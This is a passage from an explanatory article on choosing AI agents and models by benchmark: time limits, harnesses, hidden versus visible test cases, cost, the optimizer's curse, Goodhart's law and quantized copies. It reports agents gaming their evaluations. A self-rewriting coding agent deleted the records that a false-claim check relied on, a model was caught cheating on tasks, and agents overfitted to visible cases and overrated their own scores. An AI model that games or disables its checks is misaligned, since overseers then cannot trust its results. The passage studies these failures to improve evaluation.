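They then reran six of the models with shorter time limits, with four runs per task at each limit. The limits ranged from half the full time down to 1/128 of it, which is less than four minutes for an eight-hour task. The table shows average scores in percent at some of these limits, and the share of runs that the harness stopped when the limit was one eighth of the full time.

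| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full time | Runs stopped at 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 9% |
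| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 2% |

Every model did better with more time, but the order changed. Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one eighth of the full time. The two were about level at a quarter, and Fable was 10 points ahead at the full limit. Opus trailed both GPT models at every shorter limit and caught up only at the full one. A company would probably have picked Astra if it allowed one hour for an eight-hour job, and Fable if it allowed all eight.

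Cut-offs do not explain this reversal. The harness stopped 90% of Astra's runs at the shortest limit, compared with 27% of Fable's and 1% of Opus's, and Astra still had the highest score. Being stopped lowered its score less than in the earlier example because the harness graded the work as it stood when time ran out, so an agent kept any improvement it had already made to the starting solution. In the full-length main test, 91% of runs ended with the agent's own final submission, and only 7% reached the limit without one.

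The models differed more in how they used their time. Both GPT models worked up to every limit and often ran commands in the background while they kept working. The Claude models stopped on their own, Fable after 82% to 88% of the time and Opus after 60% to 75%. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish, and they submitted about twice as many versions of their work. The study doesn't establish that the Claude models were careful and the GPT models hasty, because a command that an agent waits for may be a useful test or a job that could have run in the background.

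The choice of tasks may also have helped Fable 5.2. The researchers rejected tasks on which a leading model (Sol, Astra, Opus 5.5 or the older Fable 5.1) already did well, which could put those four at a disadvantage. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Opus 5.5 gained from extra time almost as steeply as Fable 5.2 did.

### When an agent plans around its deadline

An agent that knows its time limit can change its plans long before the time runs out. Cole and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5.5. They changed only the time limit and told the model what it was. With eight hours instead of four, Opus scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task and 7.1 points higher on a storm-surge forecasting task. On each task, about 40 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run on either task reached its limit. Doubling the limit to sixteen hours on the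 aircraft task added another 10.8 points, though the interval is wide (2.1 to 19.3).

Opus's behaviour in the logs explains some of this. On most tasks, it read its deadline in the first or second step and stopped once it had too little time to make another change and fully check the result. This caution probably means that a short limit disadvantages Opus more than it would a model that will submit an unchecked change in the last minute. On the aircraft task, each agent had twelve practice flights. Opus used them up in about 51 minutes when it had four hours and in about 79 minutes when it had eight, and it usually submitted its design within 20 minutes of the last flight.

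Not every model plans this way. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft and got the same score whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen. A limit can therefore favour one model over another even when neither reaches it. The four-hour limit made a 14-point difference to Opus's score without stopping any of its runs, so checking whether runs were stopped is not enough to show that a limit had no effect.

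Agents gain less from extra time as a run goes on. On two tasks where the researchers scored the work at intervals, the second quarter of a full-length run added about 9 points and the last quarter about 2. On the aircraft task, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one. Even so, in a randomised test with Opus and Sol on five tasks, one full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than the better of two half-length runs, chosen using the test cases the agent could see.

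These results suggest testing candidate agents under the limit that users will set, and telling the agents what that limit is. For example, a customer in a chat window may wait only a minute, while a programmer who starts a job in the evening may not look at it until morning.

### The cases an agent can see

The tester also decides which examples an agent can use to check its work. In OWE-Bench, agents practised on some cases, and the researchers graded them on others that they kept hidden. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score the same finished work on both sets, it scored 18 points higher on the visible cases, on average across all 14 models. Part of this gap was deliberate, because on two tasks the practice material came from different machines or regions than the hidden cases. Without those two tasks, the gap was 12 points.

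The visible cases still gave nearly the same ranking of models as the hidden ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points higher on the visible cases and would have ranked fifth on them instead of eighth. On one task it rebuilt the two example machine parts exactly from their drawings but got similar hidden parts badly wrong. The software tasks carried this risk for all the models. Of 896 attempts, 134 passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

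The researchers gave each model the log of its own run and asked it to forecast its hidden score. The forecasts were too high by 21 points on average. The models predicted a gap of 5.5 points between visible and hidden cases.

More checking did not improve results in this study. The researchers took 192 finished pieces of work by Opus and Sol on two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging code in memory, and gave each model another hour to improve them. In half the runs, the agents received a neutral instruction. In the other half, they were told to test each change against the existing version on the visible cases and to keep the original if nothing was better. Agents told to check returned the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction, but their hidden scores were no higher. Of the 92 runs that made the work worse, 80 had a visible score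 that held steady or rose.

In most of the failures that the researchers examined closely, the agent had not tried anything resembling the hidden cases. Sol, for instance, was supposed to speed up the interpreter for a small programming language. Instead, it sped up particular practice programs and measured its success on those same programs. An agent like this can run many tests and leave a log that looks diligent. A company that pays for a slower candidate because it checks its work more should find out whether it tests cases it was not given, and whether its checks improve results on cases that only the company has.

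### One model in two harnesses

Tools and memory can matter more than time. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules an agent has to work out for itself, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI announced that the model had saturated the benchmark, but only the second score supports that claim.

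The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models, because a higher score in a company's own harness might be due to the harness. A business that will use Astra with OpenAI's features has more reason to look at the 99.9%. But it would also need to test the rival model in the rival company's best harness, because it would learn very little from comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score in the standard harness.

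Testing every model with the same harness can still favour one company's models. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI models did better with the SeeAct harness. General-purpose harnesses also did worse than those written for a particular benchmark. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

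Sometimes the test environment lacks something an agent needs. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or missing software. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at Transluce, who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing packages that the harness lacked. A candidate that tries to run its tests in such an environment may waste time on errors that don't affect a candidate that never tries.

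An extra tool does not always help. Five models did every OWE-Bench task with and without web search, and each scored practically the same either way. When the researchers told Opus and Sol to look up earlier work before writing any code, 79 of the 80 runs with access to search used it, but scores still did not improve. The agents often already knew the relevant method and had trouble adapting it to the task.

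### Counting the cost

An agent can often raise its score by calling the model repeatedly, so a ranking by accuracy alone favors agents that spend more. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and three co-authors, 2024) made this point and argued that a narrow focus on accuracy had led researchers to build needlessly complex and expensive agents. It recommended that tests report cost alongside accuracy.

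Their later leaderboard does so, and the cost differences are large. Running all of Online Mind2Web cost $171 with GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in another, yet their accuracy differed by two percentage points. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. Higher reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons, though these models are now old.

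Prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, so Kapoor and colleagues record tokens as well as dollars. A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more. In OWE-Bench, an average run by Astra used 89 million tokens and cost $235, while one by Fable 5.2 used 211 million and cost $105.

The best system therefore depends on which resource is limited. With the full time allowed, Fable scored highest. With equal numbers of tokens, Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached. With equal spending, Sol scored highest from about 33 cents to about $50 per run, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest below that range. These comparisons are equally correct, but a company that mostly cares about cost should not choose a system from a table that holds only time constant.

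Figures for score, cost and time can rule out some models, since there is little reason to pick one that costs more, takes longer and does worse than another. They don't show whether a better model is worth a higher price. In OWE-Bench, Fable scored 13.4 points more than Sol and cost about $53 more per run, or roughly $4 per extra point. A student might not pay that, though an aircraft maker presumably would.

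### When extra care is worth its price

For tasks that either succeed or fail, a company can work out the break-even point. Suppose the careful system succeeds with probability *c* and the fast one with probability *f*. A success is worth *V*, a failure causes a loss of *L*, and the careful system costs *k* more per task. Leaving out the costs that both systems share, the expected value of a task is

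careful: *cV* − (1 − *c*)*L* − *k*

fast: *fV* − (1 − *f*)*L*

Subtracting the second from the first gives (*c* − *f*)*V* + (*c* − *f*)*L* − *k*. The careful system is therefore the better choice when

(*c* − *f*) × (*V* + *L*) > *k*.

The value and the loss are added together because each extra success earns the benefit and also avoids a failure.

Suppose a careful system succeeds on 95% of tasks and a fast one on 92%, each success is worth $2, and the careful system costs 30 cents more per task. If each failure loses $20, the higher success rate is worth 0.03 × $22 = 66 cents per task, more than the extra cost. If each failure loses only $2, it is worth 0.03 × $4 = 12 cents, and the fast system is the better choice. The break-even loss is $8 per failure. A company might reasonably use the fast system to suggest document titles and the careful one to send invoices, even if each system's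 success rate were the same on both jobs.

The extra cost has to include people's time. If a programmer who costs $60 an hour waits three extra minutes, that adds $3 to the 30 cents, and a failure would have to cost more than $108 before the careful system saved money. If the job runs overnight, the waiting costs nothing and the break-even loss is $8 again. This is a good reason to use different systems for different jobs.

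Some tests use a simpler rule, a fixed cap on time. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a new version of the agent could use at most 1.2 times as much time as the old one, and the three candidates used between 1.03 and 1.18 times as much. The cap is easy to apply and stops running time from creeping up. But it would reject a version that took 1.25 times as long and prevented half of all failures, so it makes sense only where delay is itself a problem.

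The formula treats every failure as equally costly. When the two systems fail in different ways, the company should multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes. Suppose both systems succeed 92% of the time, but the careful one fails by stopping to ask, which costs $1, and the fast one fails by sending a wrong invoice, which costs $20. The careful system then saves an average of 0.08 × ($20 − $1) = $1.52 per task.

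The success rates and the loss from a failure are hard to estimate. If a failure costs $20, the careful system pays for itself when its success rate is at least 1.4 points higher. Suppose the company tests each system on a different set of 500 tasks, and the careful system succeeds on 95% and the faster one on 92%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 6 points, so the company could not be sure that the true difference is at least 1.4 points. Giving both systems the same tasks usually narrows the interval. The loss from a failure is often harder to estimate than the success rate, especially when most of it comes from rare accidents that no test of 500 tasks is likely to include.

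The success rates also have to come from a test with the same time, tools and budget that the product will have. In the opening example, the careful agent was 2.5 points behind under the short limit and 16 points ahead under the long one. If a company took its figures from the short test and then gave users the longer limit, the formula would rule out the careful agent no matter how much a failure cost.

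## Picking the best of many candidates

When a company tests twenty versions of an assistant and picks the one with the highest score, it will usually overrate its choice, even if the grader is sound and the time limit is realistic. Every score contains some error, and the top candidate's lead is probably due in part to error in its favour. In the simplest case, the top scorer is still the best choice given the scores. It becomes a poor choice when a few candidates can get far higher scores than they deserve, or when the test rewards haste that causes problems for users later.

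### Value plus error

Suppose that each candidate's score *S* is its true value *V* plus an error *E*:

*S* = *V* + *E*

Let *V* and *E* be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so the top score among 20 candidates averages 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The top scorer's true value therefore averages about 1.32, compared with 1.87 for the candidate with the highest true value and 0 for one picked at random.

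| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Value of the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

The score overstates the winner's value by a factor of two, but choosing by score still gets the company about 71% of the improvement that a perfect test would give. Testing more candidates produces a better winner but also increases the overstatement.

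On a benchmark of 200 tasks that candidates pass about 80% of the time, luck alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If the candidates' true pass rates vary by the same amount, the winner of 20 will score about 87.5% on average and have a true rate of 83.7%. The best candidate's true rate will average 85.3%. A company that advertises 87.5% is overstating its product by almost four points, but it has still made the right choice given what it knew. With 2,000 tasks, the winner would score 85.5% and have a true rate of 85.0%. (These figures treat each candidate's luck as separate. Candidates that take the same test share some of it, which makes the ranking a little more reliable.)

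### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this kind of disappointment its name. The paper studies decisions in which people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. An error that inflates an option's estimate also makes that option more likely to be chosen, so the estimates for chosen options tend to be too high.

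In Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. Their correction (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced values.

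| Distance between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported only 0.22 for a distance of 1 and 0.05 for a distance of 2 because of an error in its simulation. Disappointment therefore fades more slowly with distance than the paper first suggested. Release candidates are often close together, as with fifty variations of one prompt, so a company should expect a good deal of disappointment. Choosing the wrong candidate does little harm when they are nearly equal, but the company may wrongly conclude that its prompt writing has produced a large improvement.

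Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods before choosing. In the model above, this means multiplying a score by the share of its variance that comes from true value:

expected value = *S* × σ<sub>V</sub>² / (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>V</sub> and σ<sub>E</sub> are the standard deviations of value and error. When they are equal, the multiplier is one half, so a score of 2.64 becomes 1.32. If every candidate took the same test, this adjustment corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. It can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose σ<sub>V</sub> is 1, and one candidate scored 2.0 on a small test with a σ<sub>E</sub> of 1, while another scored 1.5 on a larger test with a σ<sub>E</sub> of 0.5. The adjusted values are 2.0 × 1/2 = 1.0 and 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2, so the second candidate has the higher expected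 value.

To use this formula, the company needs to know how much its candidates really differ, which it usually has to estimate from the same scores. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this by treating the candidates as a group and estimating their spread along with their values. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describes a second paper that used this method, published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

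### Rare flukes and rewarded haste

The reassuring result above depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of selecting strongly on a measure depends critically on the tail of the error (how often very large errors occur). The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

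A crude example shows why tails matter. The model is the same, except that each candidate has a 1% chance of a fluke that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its value. It might trigger a bug in the grader, for instance. A candidate with a fluke almost always wins, but its true value is on average no better than a random pick's. The chance of at least one fluke is 18% with 20 candidates and 87% with 200. The winner's expected true value rises with the number of candidates up to about 25, then falls as the pool grows to a few hundred.

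Flukes that have nothing to do with value can waste the company's effort, but they can't make its choice worse on average than picking at random. A test that rewards haste can. Suppose that each candidate has some skill and some haste, independent of each other and each with a standard deviation of 1. Skill and haste both raise the score, but haste costs users twice what it adds:

score = skill + haste

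true value = skill − 2 × haste

The top score among 20 candidates is again about 2.64, with skill and haste each contributing 1.32 on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore 1.32 − 2 × 1.32 = −1.32, well below the 0 expected from a random pick. The table gives the winner's expected true value in all three versions of the model.

| Candidates | Ordinary errors | Rare flukes | Rewarded haste |
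|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.78 | −0.82 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.09 | −1.32 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 | −1.77 |
| 200 | 1.94 | 0.59 | −1.94 |

When the test rewards haste, each extra candidate makes the expected outcome worse, because a larger pool contains hastier candidates, which score higher. This result depends on the net harm haste does to users, after counting the time it saves. If that harm is half of what haste adds to the score, the top scorer of 20 candidates has an expected outcome of 0.66, and choosing by score still helps. Choosing by score breaks even when the harm equals what haste adds to the score. For casual questions, haste may even be a net benefit, and then it makes sense for the test to reward speed.

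### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a metric can fail when it is optimized into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur in the same decision, but they call for different responses.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of luck in the first model. Anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. This is probably why, when a company tests twenty system prompts on 200 tasks, the best one does worse the following week. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of Goodhart the simplest and most fundamental, and unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to overcome, because a Bayesian adjustment can correct for it.

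Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can tolerate. The airline benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues examined has a similar limit. In nine of its 50 tasks, the official solution contradicts the airline's policy, so an agent that always follows the policy should score no more than 82%. A higher score may well mean a better agent up to that level, but any points beyond it have to come from breaking the policy. *Embedded Agency* points out that such a change is hard to anticipate because it can be sharp, and data from ordinary candidates don't reveal it in advance.

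Causal Goodhart occurs when someone notices that a feature goes along with good results and intervenes to produce more of it, but the results don't improve. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which verified their work succeeded more often. A company might respond by adding a line to one candidate's prompt requiring three tests before every answer, and get three tests that could never have failed. Cole and colleagues' instruction to test each change did not raise hidden scores either.

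*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of answers as its example of the causal kind. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but an automatic judge that has learned to reward length will pick long answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal if the company only chose among existing answers, because their causal kind requires someone to change something. So a company that only chooses among finished candidates mainly has to worry about luck and extremes, while one that edits candidates to resemble past winners also has to worry about causes.

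Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party with different goals responds to the metric. In a familiar but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people started breeding them. In model selection, the other party could be a supplier that tunes its product to the benchmark a customer uses, a laboratory that tries many private variants on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best, or the model itself. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak to manipulate a metric actively, but warned that later ones might do so. By June 2026, METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks.

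*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since Goodhart was writing about attempts at control, and regressional errors come from luck, which can occur without any such attempt. But luck affects every comparison of candidates, so a company should rule it out before looking for other explanations.

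### A larger pool with a worse winner

In *The Little Scientist* (2026), independent researcher Travis Smith tested whether choosing from a larger pool can lower true performance. He had the language model GLM-4.7 write programs that search DNA for motifs, the short patterns to which transcription factors (proteins that control gene activity) bind. A separate agent wrote each program in one attempt, without feedback. One pool of 114 programs came from a long prompt that guided the model through the steps of the scientific method, including a hypothesis and a numerical prediction. The other pool came from a prompt without those steps, and Smith scored 83 of its programs on both of his tests.

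The proxy tested programs on 15 transcription factors, and the fuller benchmark tested them on 53. In the fuller benchmark, programs had to distinguish DNA that a protein binds from random stretches of the human genome. Its score is the probability that a program ranks a bound sequence above an unbound one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The proxy used the same kind of score but seems to have added a bonus for speed, since some proxy scores in the study exceed 1.

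To simulate a choice, Smith drew a number of programs at random from one pool, took the one with the highest proxy score, and looked up its score on the fuller benchmark. He repeated this 5,000 times for each draw size. As the draw got larger, the chosen program's true performance rose and then levelled off in the pool from the shorter prompt, but fell in the pool from the long prompt.

A single program caused the fall. For most programs in both pools, the proxy and the fuller score rose together. But the program with the highest proxy score in the long-prompt pool, about 0.87, did so badly on the fuller benchmark that Smith calls it pathological. A random draw of 15 programs includes it about one time in eight, and choosing by the proxy selects it whenever it is drawn. Larger draws include it more often, much like the flukes in the model. The program with the best fuller score in either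 pool, 0.876, had a proxy score of 0.802, only half a standard deviation above its pool's average, so anyone choosing by the proxy would have passed over it.

This experiment shows that selection alone can do harm, without training or repeated editing, but not that the long prompt was to blame. If every program had a one in 114 chance of being pathological, a pool of 83 would contain none about 48% of the time, so the difference between the pools could easily be luck. The study also has only one author and used one model and one scientific task, and its programs are not assistants that could be careful or careless.

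Smith also let agents revise their programs repeatedly against the proxy, which did more damage. In one run, the fuller score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then dropped to 0.699, while the proxy score climbed to 1.019, the highest in the study. A program from the middle of that run was better than the eventual winner. In several other runs, the final programs scored about 1.0 on the proxy but either scored 0.58 to 0.60 on the fuller benchmark or found no motifs in real data.

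### An agent that defeated a check for false claims

Automated selection can also reward a candidate for disabling the test. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own software. The system scores each new version to decide which ones to build on. One experiment tried to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. An automatic check looked for these claims using a record of real tool use.

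One version reduced the false claims somewhat and scored 1.67. Another scored highly without solving the problem. It removed part of the record-keeping that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave that part alone. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents rewrote themselves. This kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

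The check tested whether an agent's account of its own work was true, which is close to measuring carefulness. A company that chose by its result could have released a version that still made false claims and also kept worse records. The score did not reflect this, though a person comparing the version's code with its predecessor's could have found the deletion quickly. In *The Little Scientist*, Travis Smith took the stronger precaution of moving the grading code where his agents could neither change it nor see the test labels. That protects the grader, but it would not have been enough in the Darwin Gödel Machine case, where the agent altered the evidence the grader used.

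### Good predictors that choose badly

Some measures are accurate but still lead developers to pick the wrong candidate. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examines small neural networks for biology, which predict things like how well a molecule crosses a membrane or how cancer cells respond to a drug. Developers often have to choose a network before they have data from the conditions in which they will use it. The researchers tried choosing by a signal that takes little compute to calculate from a network's internal activity on its training data. On most tasks, the signal correlated with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network performs in use than in training.

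In each repetition of the experiment, the researchers trained 48 versions of a network and used different selection rules to choose among them. Selecting by the new signal did not reliably find the best one. A network's error in use is its training error plus the gap between the two, so predicting the gap well is not enough to pick the best network. Suppose one network has a training error of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, and another has a training error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.2. If the signal predicts both gaps correctly, selecting the smaller gap picks the first network, even though the second has the lower error in use, 0.4 against 0.6.

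On one protein task, the networks picked by the signal had lower average error than those picked by the usual method in all 20 repetitions, but they had mostly collapsed. In a typical pick, 99.8% of the internal units were inactive, and the network gave practically the same answer for every protein. A constant guess near the average gave a low error on that task but couldn't help find better proteins. The empty agent that scored 38% on a customer-service benchmark is a similar case. The protein networks are far smaller than language models, so the result may not carry over in detail, but the arithmetic about gaps applies to any system.

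Limited staff time can also make the more accurate candidate the wrong choice. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that flag people for attention, such as patients at risk of sepsis, when staff can help only some of them. The usual measure for comparing such systems is AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. AUC gives equal weight to every possible cut-off for raising an alert, but a hospital with limited staff will use only some of them. A system can get a high AUC by ranking low-risk patients well, but that doesn't help patients if staff never get that far down the list.

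In a simulation based on data from eight New York hospitals, a model with an AUC of 0.806 outperformed one with an AUC of 0.826 by up to 22.8% in the number of patients needing care who received it, when each model used its own best cut-off. The typical advantage was smaller.

The best cut-off depends on how many people will respond and how many the staff can see. In Chan and colleagues' example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for help, which rises to 60% if the service contacts them. Contacting the 40 people with the highest scores produces 40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.1 = 30 requests. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, so it should contact 60 people. If it has only ten places, it should contact 30, because with random allocation, more requests would let less urgent cases take places from more urgent ones. Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose the cut-off in either case. Likewise,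 a company whose reviewers can read twenty alerts a day should compare candidates on their first twenty alerts.

Other proxies work well for choosing among models. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 language models on difficult reasoning tests without having them take the tests. They gave each model solutions written by expert systems and measured how well it predicted each next piece of text. Their best combination of measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual results, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Average error in predicting ordinary web text, a common yardstick, had a correlation of only 0.36. These proxies predict accuracy on reasoning problems, so they may be unrelated to whether a model stays within its instructions.

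Patel and colleagues' results also contain an example of the optimizer's curse. When they chose from 80 measures using all the results, the best single measure reached 0.62 and the best combination of three reached 0.88. When they chose measures on some tests and checked them on others, the figures fell to 0.54 and 0.78. Part of the drop came from having fewer models and tests to choose with. But there are 82,160 ways to choose three measures from 80, and some will fit any given set of results by luck.

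### Fewer candidates, fresh data and a second test

Testing fewer candidates is the easiest remedy, but often a poor one. In the basic model, going from 20 candidates to 5 lowers both the overstatement and the winner's true value by 0.5. A smaller pool does better only when there is a real danger of large flukes or of scores that reward haste, and a company rarely knows this in advance. Before looking at the scores, it can at least remove candidates that it would refuse to release for other reasons. It can also count every variation it tried, including those that nobody recorded as candidates. That count should include repeated attempts to pass a release gate.

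The final comparison should use tasks that played no part in earlier choices. Nagarsekar and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people who repeatedly use the same limited data to make choices can overfit to it even if no model trains on it. Keeping the data fresh takes some effort. In Travis Smith's study, a temporary leak let two agents read the project's leaderboard and submit copies of an earlier winner, so he deleted the 36 runs from that period.

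Fresh tasks also have to resemble real use. On one of the protein tasks, every protein in the training data was less fit than any the networks were later used on, and the networks' ranking on held-back training data had almost no relation to their ranking on the later proteins. The best network for the later proteins was four times as wide as the one that scored best on the held-back data. Holding back more data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured the ranking on less fit proteins more precisely.

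Re-testing the winner shows how much of its lead was luck. In the basic model, the winner of 20 scores 2.64 on the first test and, on average, 1.32 on an independent second one, which equals its expected true value. The company can publish the second figure and drop the first. It can also choose better by testing all 20 candidates twice and going by the average, which raises the winner's expected true value from 1.32 to about 1.52. When tests are expensive, the company can re-test only the top five and keep most of this gain. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $105 per run on OWE-Bench, so repeating all 208 of its runs would cost about $22,000. However, a company that keeps re-testing a favourite until it does well is again selecting for luck.

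Repeating the same kind of test can't detect rewarded haste. In the haste model, the winner's score contains no luck, so the winner will score 2.64 again on new tasks while its true value stays at −1.32. A stable score on a second benchmark that also ignores forbidden edits is therefore weak evidence of quality.

The company needs a second measure whose errors differ from the benchmark's, such as a reviewer's count of forbidden edits and unsupported claims in a sample of logs. Suppose this measure equals minus haste plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the company adds it to the score, haste cancels out and leaves skill plus noise. The winner of 20 candidates then has an expected true value of +1.32. Even a poor measure of care can be worth adding, as long as its errors don't favour the same candidates as the benchmark's errors do.

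## Replacing a model with a compressed copy

Sometimes the faster candidate is a smaller copy of a model the company has already tested and approved, made to cost less to run or to fit on a phone. The copy only has to do as well as the original, and the usual evidence is that its benchmark scores have hardly fallen. But a copy can keep its scores while giving different answers from the original, and some copies with stable scores refuse far fewer harmful requests.

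Many of these copies come from quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. This slightly changes nearly all of the numbers, whereas lowering the reasoning effort or shortening the prompt doesn't change them.

### How quantization works

A language model contains billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. A 4-bit copy allows each weight only 16 possible values, so the software has to round. It splits the weights into small groups, often of 64, and gives each group its own scale.

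Suppose the smallest weight in a group is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced levels across that range are 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.137 is closest to the level at 0.15, so the file stores that level's number and the model uses 0.15 instead of 0.137. The rounding error is 0.013, and no weight in the group can be off by more than 0.025. Using 8 bits instead of 4 would give 256 levels and reduce the largest possible error to about 0.0015.

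The 64 weights take up 256 bits. The group's lowest value and its spacing take another 16 bits each, for a total of 288 bits, or 4.5 per weight. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.9. The compressed copy often runs faster too. To write each token for a single user, the processor has to fetch nearly all the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If fetching took all the time, the copy would be about 3.6 times as fast. The real gain is usually smaller, partly because the software has to convert the stored numbers back.

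Each rounding error is tiny, but together they add up to a noticeable disturbance. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured the rounding error in two small models at typically about 9% of the size of the weights.

There are several ways to round a model's values, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can contain quite different errors. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose the stored values. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, has formats with names like Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, in which the digit after the Q gives the approximate number of bits per value.

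### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and so does its compressed copy.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The original model and the compressed copy both have 70% accuracy, but 60 answers went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, so 12% of the outcomes differ.

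Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, named these changes *flips* and believed they were the first to identify them in compressed models. They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the originals, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only an 8-bit version of GPTQ had very few flips. Their measure leaves out questions where the two models gave different wrong answers. On multiple-choice tests, counting those would have raised the number of flips by 20% to 40%.

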